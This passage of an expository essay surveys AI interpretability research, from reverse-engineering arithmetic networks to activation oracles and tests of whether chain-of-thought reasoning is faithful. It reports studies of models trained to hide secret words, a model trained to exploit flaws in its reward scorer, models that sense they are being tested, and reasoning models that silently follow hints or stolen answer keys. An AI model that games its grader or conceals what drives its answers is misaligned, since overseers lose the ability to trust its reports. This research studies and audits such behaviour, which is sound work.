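| Does this set of features guarantee the decision? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Do any $k$ features guarantee the decision? | NP-complete | fast | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features lead to a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

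"Fast" means that the time grows only as a power of the problem's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and theorists believe $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Multilayer networks are never easier than the simpler models and are usually harder. Neither of the two simpler kinds is always easier, so which is more interpretable in this sense depends on the question. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people find understandable.

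These explanations are all short, because a set of features that guarantees a decision can't be longer than the input. But finding the shortest one can be hard. A network may classify an input in a fraction of a second, while an explainer may need an astronomical number of steps to find the shortest reason for the decision. These results therefore come closer to the complexity-gap argument than any theorem about the length of explanations does. Still, the explainer only needs more time, since a short program with little memory could try every possible set in turn.

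The results also concern the hardest cases. To check whether changing up to three of 1,000 on/off features reverses a decision, one needs to run the model at most about 167 million times, which is feasible for a small network.

### Tests on trained networks

Some feature attribution methods give little information about any network, simple or complex. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a network supposedly used. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and made new maps. If a map reflects what the network learned, it should change when the weights are randomized. Maps based on plain gradients did change, but those from some other popular methods stayed almost the same and mostly traced the edges of objects in the picture. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the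 weights and still mislead.

*Signal or noise?* tested networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, but their attribution maps had an average correlation of only 0.52, and 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal rhythm. The paper suggests that the networks may have learned different but equally valid representations. If so, each map could be right about its own network, but it would be a mistake to treat any one of them as a discovery about the heart.

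The maps also show only location. If a map highlights the T-wave, a bump that appears as the heart muscle recovers after each beat, the network might be using the bump's height, shape or timing, and a doctor would want to know which.

Even for linear models, people can draw the wrong conclusion from correct scores. Suppose one sensor measures temperature plus electrical interference, and a second measures only the interference. The best model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading has no statistical relation to the temperature, but SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all give it a nonzero score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* counts this as a failure, because readers will think the second reading is related to the temperature. But the score describes the model correctly, since the model does use the second sensor.

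Another difficulty is that attribution methods need a single number to explain, such as the probability of one particular next word, but a language model produces a whole text. Suzuki and Wang therefore class SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that describe only part of a chat model's behaviour. Explaining each word of a 500-word answer to a 1,000-word prompt would take 500,000 scores, far more than anyone would read, and they still wouldn't show how the words of the prompt interact.

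### Adding scores for groups of features

If the model's complexity were always the problem, only much longer explanations would help. For the "exactly one" model, a single additional score is enough. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be $+1$ for on and $-1$ for off. The function is then

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2,$$

so a constant and one score for the pair describe it exactly. The original failure came from the design of the method, which had no place for a score that belongs to two inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes the same point more generally. It proves that ordinary attribution can't represent certain very simple functions in which one group of features is correlated, and that scores for groups of features can.

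Zhang and colleagues use formulas with such group terms for real models. On data such as film reviews and photographs, their surrogates had up to 31.8 times lower error than other methods. This was partly because they allowed a few different surrogates for different inputs, which gave up some consistency.

Group scores stop helping when a model needs too many of them. With 20 on/off features there are 1,048,576 possible groups, counting the empty one, so a full set of group scores has as many numbers as the table of outputs. A function that outputs 1 when an odd number of the 20 features are on needs only a constant and one of these scores, but a table filled in by coin tosses needs nearly all of them. No better design can shorten the random table's exact explanation by much. Only this second kind of failure is due to a complexity gap. Large models probably have both problems, because they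 combine features in regular ways and also store many unrelated facts.

Even a full set of group scores would describe only the model's outputs. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* recounts that the designers of integrated gradients required two networks with the same output for every input to get the same scores, however differently they work inside. This requirement is reasonable for finding out which inputs matter, but it means the scores can't distinguish a network that has learned a general method from one that has memorised the same answers. Researchers have to examine the weights and activations to tell those apart.

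## How much of a network reverse-engineering has recovered

Reverse-engineering a network means working out, from its weights and activations, the steps by which it computes its answers. The most thorough results so far come from small networks that do arithmetic. In language models, researchers have found pieces of mechanisms, but the parts they can't explain still affect what the model does.

### A network that adds on a circle

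Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 gives 37. Judging by its layer sizes, the transformer has about 227,000 weights. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums, and it eventually got almost all the others right.

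The network turns addition into rotation:

1. The first weights convert each number $a$ into a point on a circle, with coordinates $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network does this for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. The attention module and a block of 512 neurons combine the points for $a$ and $b$ into the point for $a+b$. They use school trigonometry, such as the rule $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$, where $x$ is the angle for $a$ and $y$ is the angle for $b$.
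3. The last weights give each possible answer $c$ a score, which is a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the five values of $k$.

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $a+b-c$ is zero or a multiple of 113, so the right answer gets the highest score. A single value of $k$ would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k=14$ alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. If we add all five cosines with equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

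Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation and measuring the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. When they kept only the five frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they removed the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. The network therefore relies on the recovered algorithm, and most of what the algorithm leaves out slightly hurts performance.

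The weight file can have such a short explanation because the function is simple and the network computes it wastefully. For example, 44 neurons work on $k=14$. Grokking, the shift from memorising to a general method, also removed much of what would have been hard to describe. Weight decay, a rule that kept shrinking the weights during training, eventually removed the memorised answers because the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising the sums.

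Because Nanda and colleagues knew the mechanism, they could see the circular method forming before it was visible in the network's outputs. The method began to form after about 1,400 passes through the training data, but the network's loss on new sums dropped only after about 9,400.

### What the account left out

Nanda and colleagues described the network as fully reverse-engineered. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that the earlier account covers what enters and leaves the block of neurons, but not how the neurons carry out the trigonometry. Each neuron only computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, so it isn't obvious how the neurons multiply cosines.

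Yip and colleagues solved this problem for a related kind of network, which adds modulo 59 and uses what researchers call the "pizza" algorithm. It averages the points for $a$ and $b$, which gives a point at half the angle of $a+b$, and the neurons then double the angle. The doubling works because

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\big(0, \cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi)\big)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

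The right-hand side is the score the network has to compute. Each neuron adds one thin rectangle to the area under the curve on the left, so a few hundred neurons approximate the integral quite well. The same explanation held for another 150 networks.

Even these accounts don't meet the strict definition of a complete explanation that Suzuki and Wang use, which requires the exact probability of every output. In Nanda's network, five weighted cosines account for 95 percent of the variation in the 1.4 million scores, but reproducing the remaining 5 percent would take a much longer description. A reader who knows only that the network adds modulo 113 can still predict nearly every answer.

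An explanation of one network may also fail for another trained on the same task. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found that changing the training settings produced different circuits. Transformers used a few frequencies, while simpler networks without attention used about half as many as there are possible input numbers.

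Networks that multiply modulo a prime looked harder to explain because they seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to researchers looking for waves that suit addition. A tool that suits multiplication finds only a few frequencies. The network converts multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$, so $2 \times 4$ is $3^{2+4} = 3^6$, which equals 1. A mechanism can therefore look complicated only because it is described in the wrong terms.

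### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

People can easily overestimate how well they understand a network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests an explanation by using it to prove that a network has at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every possible input also proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding, but it takes a huge amount of computation. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof.

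The networks read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. If the input is 40, 39, 12 and 5, the 40 gets about 77 percent of the attention.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks, with an average accuracy of 99.92 percent, and tried 102 ways of proving it:

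| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | about $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Split the network into separate paths and check each | about $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use the way attention grows with a number's size | about $2^{21}$ | 70.2% at best |

Splitting the network into paths reduces the computation the proof needs by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Using more of the mechanism reduces the computation by another factor of 16, but the guarantee gets much worse, falling almost to zero for some proofs. The networks are as accurate as before, but the guarantees are weaker because the proofs must assume that everything the explanation leaves out combines in the most harmful way possible.

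This assumption is very pessimistic. The weights contain small, apparently patternless irregularities that hardly affect the output in practice. But when Gross and colleagues simplified several sets of weights at once, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't add up. If so, even a network with a simple algorithm contains a part that nobody can explain briefly or show to be harmless with a short proof.

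Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, proof length takes computing time into account. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can also grade explanations that researchers found in other ways. The explainer's complexity therefore doesn't affect the grade. But so far the evidence comes from toy tasks. The networks that find the largest number in a list have only one layer, with no block of neurons after the attention module. Yip and colleagues extended the method to such a block by proving limits on its error without running every pair of numbers through it.

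### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave over

In a language model, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time doesn't get researchers very far. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate the mixture. It takes a list of activations $h$ from the language model and computes

$$z = \max(0, W_1 h + b_1), \qquad \hat h = W_2 z + b_2.$$

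The list $z$ is usually much longer than $h$. Training pushes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping nearly all the entries of $z$ at zero. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "legal language".

The difference $h - \hat h$ is the part that the features don't explain. To find out how much it matters, researchers run the language model with $\hat h$ in place of $h$ and measure how much worse it predicts text. Predictions generally get worse, so the unexplained part contains information that the model uses. In the addition network, by contrast, deleting the unexplained part improved performance.

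A small increase in loss can matter because it adds up over a text. If the loss rises by 0.1 per token, a passage of 100 tokens becomes about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) times less probable.

The features may also differ from the units the model actually uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder already assumes that the model's concepts are rarely active and add together linearly. Barez and colleagues list several problems with the method. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and some split one concept into many. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features.

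### Tracing a single answer

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one to the next. In 2025 Anthropic published attribution graphs, which trace these steps for one prompt at a time. The method replaces the model's blocks of neurons with a more readable substitute built from features, then calculates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the next word. When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which lead to the answer "Austin".

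Each graph covers the model's behavior on a single prompt. It includes separate nodes for whatever the substitute gets wrong, so the gaps are visible. It doesn't explain why the model attended to particular earlier words, which may be the interesting part. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only a minority of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, they had recovered only part of the mechanism.

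In 2025, OpenAI took a different approach and trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has few connections, and researchers can isolate small circuits that perform simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. These models need more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability. They are also new models, so explaining them doesn't explain the ones people already use. The approach resembles Rudin's advice to use readable models from the start, and it gives up some performance to get a shorter explanation.

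In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues name complete mechanistic understanding as one of six research directions and list incompleteness and scale among the problems still open.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

The difficulty may be that researchers don't yet have good enough methods, or that no fast method exists. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that finding the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and the connections between them) that reproduces a network's output is NP-hard, both for a single input and for all inputs at once. Most theorists therefore expect that no fast general method exists for this task.

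Finding the smallest circuit stays hard even when that circuit is small and the network has only four layers. There are about 300 billion billion ways to choose 10 neurons out of 512, and under standard assumptions no general method can avoid the explosive growth in the number of candidates. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of its size. But these proofs don't rule out a fast method whose circuits are always at most, say, three times the smallest size, which could still be useful.

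It is still easy to check whether a proposed circuit gives the right output on one input, by running it once. It is also easy to find a circuit that needs at least one of its neurons. Suppose the full network gives the right output, but a circuit with none of the 512 neurons gives the wrong one. If we add the neurons in any fixed order, at some point a single neuron must turn a wrong output into a right one. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in nine runs. The circuit containing every neuron added up to that point may be much larger than necessary, but removing the last neuron added breaks it.

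The hardness results cover every possible network, including ones that nobody would get by training. The proof takes a puzzle about finding a group of people at a party who all know each other, and builds a network whose smallest circuit solves it. A network trained to add has much more helpful structure. Its neurons fall into groups by frequency, which Nanda and colleagues found with standard mathematics. Adolfi and colleagues themselves conclude that practical methods will have to rely on knowledge of such structure. The theorems don't settle whether trained language models are more like the addition network or the network built from the puzzle.

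These results weaken one reason to hope that more complex explainers would do better. They apply to any method, whether people or machines carry it out, so a larger model would also run out of time searching for the smallest circuit in an unfavourable network.

### Several circuits for one network

A network can also contain several circuits that explain its output equally well. The construction in Adolfi and colleagues' proof gives a simple example. Suppose six people are at the party, in two separate groups of three friends, and the puzzle asks for a group of three. The corresponding network has 14 neurons: six for the people, six for the friendships and two others. A circuit needs only eight of them, the six for one group and the two others. Either group will do, so the network contains two circuits of the same size that give the same output but share only two neurons.

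A researcher who found one of these circuits could correctly call it sufficient, but it would not be the only mechanism. Deleting it might not change the output, because the other circuit would still be there, and the researcher might then conclude that the first circuit was irrelevant. A full explanation requires testing combinations of parts, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

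Real networks show signs of the same problem. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests they are highly redundant. Because the features of sparse autoencoders are unstable, two researchers could also describe the same activations in different terms and both reproduce them fairly well.

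Sometimes more evidence settles the matter. The "pizza" networks were puzzling because their scores looked more like those of Nanda's algorithm. Both earlier descriptions were incomplete. Yip and colleagues found that these networks also use a second set of frequencies, each double one of the main ones, which compensates where the pizza method fails.

### Is full reverse-engineering a mistake?

An essay in AI Frontiers argues that the field should put fewer resources into explaining models from the bottom up and plan on the assumption that this won't succeed. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, the essay argues, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. Shorter explanations leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The essay recommends studying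 AI at a higher level, as meteorologists study the weather without tracking every molecule in the air.

The essay also reports that researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and that the components they identified did worse when the task's format changed slightly. A neuron in another language model, BERT, seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different dataset. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind made them a lower priority in March 2025.

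These failures are good evidence that current methods don't give reliable explanations of large models. The argument about length is weaker, because nobody has to fit an explanation into a paragraph. Engineers understand aircraft with the help of documents that no one person has read in full. The essay's preferred alternative, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons, also leaves out rare cases. (The essay's writer helped to develop that alternative.)

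Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the opposite view as a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important about how an intelligence of a suitable class behaves, if they have enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. The conjecture fails if models depend heavily on "alien concepts", which affect what a model does but which people couldn't understand through any explanation.

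Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that some intelligences may be able to explain any other in the same class, much as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. This is almost the reverse of Hayek's position. They haven't yet defined the classes, and they say they offer no arguments for the conjecture. The weak form of the conjecture also needs a way to measure "most", since one rare output can matter more than all the others.

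The multiplication networks give the optimists some support, because an algorithm that had looked less interpretable became readable once someone chose the right mathematics. But that mathematics had been known for centuries. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to write a good essay or judge whether a joke is funny, so researchers who study those abilities don't know what to look for.

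## Explaining a model with another large model

Large language models can process far more activations than a person could read, and since 2023 researchers have used them to explain other models. If Hayek was right, explainers this complex should do better than simple tools such as feature attribution.

### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented an automatic method for describing single neurons. It used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. The method has three steps:

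1. GPT-4 receives passages of text, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "words about weddings".
2. GPT-4 then receives only the explanation and a text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations. The score is close to 1 if they rise and fall together and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

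The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one neuron in 300, scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons weren't very interesting.

Even a high score can be misleading. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but this kind of scoring penalises explanations only lightly for predicting too many activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations more strictly, by checking whether a neuron responds to every text that mentions the concept and to no others. Even the explanations with the best scores had high error rates. The paper also tested whether replacing a neuron's activation with its value on a different input changed the model's behaviour as the explanation implied,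 and found little or no effect.

A better explainer might not have helped much, because neurons that respond to several unrelated things may have no short correct description. OpenAI lists this among the method's limitations.

### Models that answer questions about activations

Later methods feed many activations directly into a language model and ask it questions in ordinary English. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a copy of the target model to answer such questions. They gave the target model instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and had a GPT model write questions and answers about each instruction. The copy, which they call the decoder, learned to answer the questions correctly from the target's activations. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the system from the released code and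 weights, but other groups have trained decoders on the same data.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used more varied training data, with about a million examples. They combined Pan's questions with yes/no questions, such as "Is this statement true?", from seven existing datasets. They also trained the decoder, which they call an oracle, to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after those the activations came from. Any text can supply examples for this prediction task, so nobody has to write questions for it.

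The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds the target's activations $v$ to the oracle's own activations $h$ at each placeholder:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The fraction has the direction of $v$ and length 1, and multiplying it by $\lVert h\rVert$ gives it the same length as $h$. Activations from different layers therefore have the same length after this scaling.

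### Secrets hidden in a model

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. In one test, called Taboo, 20 versions of the model Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle, which was trained only on activations from the ordinary Gemma model, named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that examines the model's internals. In another test, the target model follows an instruction written in base64, a standard way of encoding text, without revealing the instruction. The oracle got 59 percent right, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. An oracle trained only on Pan's data did about as well as the earlier methods.

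Taboo is the stronger evidence, because the secret word was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training on activations. Karvonen and colleagues say that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but anyone can decode base64, so the oracle might have reconstructed the encoded text and decoded it itself instead of using the target's decoding. Looking inside the model also isn't always necessary. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than simply having the model continue a text that begins with words like "The secret is".

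The oracle is wrong about the Taboo word four times out of five, and it gives an answer even when it has little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suggest asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. In their version of Taboo, this raised accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 percent but left an answer in only 19.4 percent of cases. The filter discarded more than half of the correct answers along with nearly all the wrong ones, leaving a correct answer in about 18 percent of all cases.

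An oracle's answers can also be less informative than the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle nearly always said no, so it was right only half the time. But in pairs of cases where one involved flattery and the other didn't, it gave "yes" a higher probability in the case with flattery 83 percent of the time.

Bauer and colleagues also improved the training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from its activations. The new questions, together with technical changes, raised the score on the team's set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still hallucinate frequently, and researchers can often learn the same thing by reading the model's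 written reasoning.

### From activations to text and back

Training an oracle to answer questions requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answers to the most interesting questions about a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this problem by training two models together. The verbaliser turns the activations at one token into text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activations from that text alone. Both start as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study.

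If $h$ is the original list of activations, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average over many texts, their measure of success is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}.$$

The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. Training starts with summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This first stage gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that lead to good reconstructions, which raises the score to 0.6 to 0.8.

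Some loss is hard to avoid. Each text has fewer than 500 tokens, which at 17 bits each hold at most about 8,500 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. As with sparse autoencoders, the lost information may affect what the model does.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor could also have developed a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

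But many of the texts' specific claims are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Claims about the general theme are more often right than claims about details, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. So a good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate. These comparisons cover only claims about the input, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model believes or plans could be more or less reliable.

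### Who explains the explainer?

Each of these explainers is a network that nobody can explain, so Cheng's question of who explains the explainer applies to each new one too. Africa (2026), in *Using an LLM to explain itself, and the limitations of such methods*, adds that the explainer and the target share data and representations, so the explainer isn't an independent check on the target, and a copy of a model may have the same blind spots as the original.

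People don't need to know how an explainer found its answer if they can check the answer, as with the factors of 8,051. Researchers have checked explanations of models in several ways.

One way to test an explanation is to see whether it leads to something new that turns out to be true. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had taken one user for a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they later found such examples. The discovery was useful, but one success doesn't show how many other leads failed.

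They also tested more systematically whether Opus 4.6 suspects that it is being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the verbaliser's texts expressed this suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts. On seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 itself never wrote that it suspected a test. The verbaliser's texts also expressed the suspicion in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. When they rewrote prompts from eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every case.

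These predictions could come true even if the model's activations did not represent the prompt as a test. The verbaliser might detect from the activations that the prompt looks like an exam question and infer that it is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could infer more than the activations contain. They got stronger evidence by changing the activations. On the same prompts, adding a direction associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

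Another way to check an explanation is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. When Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet, the verbaliser's text at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations at that point. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

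The edit might just have made words about mice more likely. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt included a statement that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text made odd answers more common than a random change to the activations did, even though the edit didn't include a number. This is better evidence that the text captured something the model used, but the researchers found the model's behaviour brittle and couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public service. An edit also tests only the claim it changes, so the rest of the text could still be wrong.

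Researchers can also plant a fact in a model and see whether the explainer finds it, as in Taboo. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing a made-up Oxford study. AI agents had to find the reason for the model's odd behaviour. Agents with a verbaliser sometimes succeeded without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The website Noqta gives success rates of 12 to 15 percent with the verbaliser and under 3 percent for the alternatives.

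However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained information about the made-up study. Its account of the study may have come from those weights rather than from the activations. Learning the secret would help an auditor either way, but the test doesn't show that the verbaliser translates activations accurately. Taboo avoids this problem because the oracle started from the ordinary model.

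Failing to find a secret is also weak evidence that a model has none. A verbaliser trained on a later layer of the same model mentioned some of the odd preferences but never the scoring program. And a planted secret is probably easier to find than most of what a model picks up in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues say their tests used models altered in only a few narrow ways.

### Answers that come from the explainer

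In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether explainers need the activations, using six kinds of factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. A decoder trained on Pan's data and given activations from the model Llama answered 64 percent correctly, as did an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text. With another model, Ministral, the decoder got 61 percent and the text-only version 68 percent.

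The decoder may just be working out what the prompt was and answering from that. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as the decoder's on most kinds of question. Researchers therefore learn little about the target from a high score on such questions, beyond the prompt they already have.

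To separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's, they trained targets on biographies of invented people, then gave them prompts that contained the person's name but not the answer. When people's countries matched their names, the decoder got the country right 72 percent of the time. After Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3 percent. When the foods, sports and other facts were also invented, the decoder scored 0 on every kind of question. (It might have detected something and had no words for it, since it had never come across these foods and sports.)

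Training the decoder on invented biographies as well raised its average score to 24 percent, but it still averaged 27 percent when given activations from a model that had never seen the biographies. Those activations contained no information about the people in the biographies, so the decoder was answering from its own knowledge or guessing. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some guesses would have been right.

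Karvonen and colleagues had more success with their own version of the shuffled biographies. Their oracles got about 14 percent right on models with public weights, compared with about 5 percent for untrained copies, and 35 percent on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never seen the biographies, so at least some of the improvement probably came from the activations, although training may also have made the oracles better at guessing popular foods and sports. When they asked the target models open-ended questions about these people, the models got more than 80 percent right, so asking a model was much more reliable for facts it isn't hiding.

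### Capability and similarity

In OpenAI's neuron experiments, explanations scored higher on average when the explainer was more capable and lower when the target model was larger. Both results fit the prediction that an explainer must be more complex than its target, but they may have other causes. OpenAI suggests that larger targets may score worse because their later layers are harder to explain. A more capable explainer also knows more about the world, which could account for its higher scores. GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people.

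Results from the newer methods don't isolate the effect of model size or capability. Karvonen and colleagues trained the Haiku oracle differently from the others, so its higher score on the biographies may have nothing to do with capability. The verbaliser for Opus 4.6 did better than those for two smaller Claude models on four of five tests, but Opus 4.6's activations were reconstructed less accurately, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the amount of training separately for each model. They warn against treating the results as a controlled comparison of model sizes.

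An explainer's similarity to its target may matter more than its size. Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder to read activations from Llama, a model of the same size. It answered only 8 percent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 61 percent for a Llama decoder reading the same layer. Ministral got 68 percent right from the text alone, so it failed mainly because it couldn't read another model's activations, not because it lacked the knowledge. This was a single pair of models, and better training might close the gap.

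## Do models' stated reasons match what drives their answers?

The explainer most similar to a model is the model itself, and anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The reasons it gives usually sound sensible, but they can be false, as people's reasons can. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have affected their choice.

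Nisbett and Wilson knew these reports were wrong because the pairs differed only in position. Experimenters can test a language model similarly by changing something that alters its answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions the change.

### Hints that change the answer

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added misleading features to the questions they gave language models, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features shifted the models' answers, but the models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering, didn't mention them.

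Companies have since trained reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on multiple-choice exam questions. They used six kinds of hint:

- an expert's opinion
- a claim that the model had chosen this answer before
- a visual pattern that pointed to the answer
- an answer key in the question's metadata
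- the answer that an automatic grader expected
- an answer from a key that someone had obtained without permission

When the models switched to an answer hinted at in the prompt, Claude's chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't due to lack of space.

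According to Young, further training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates only modestly before the improvement levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints more often for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young then gave similar hints to 12 reasoning models with public weights, including DeepSeek-R1. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across models and had almost no relation to model size. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4 percent of the time, but the claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5 percent of the time.

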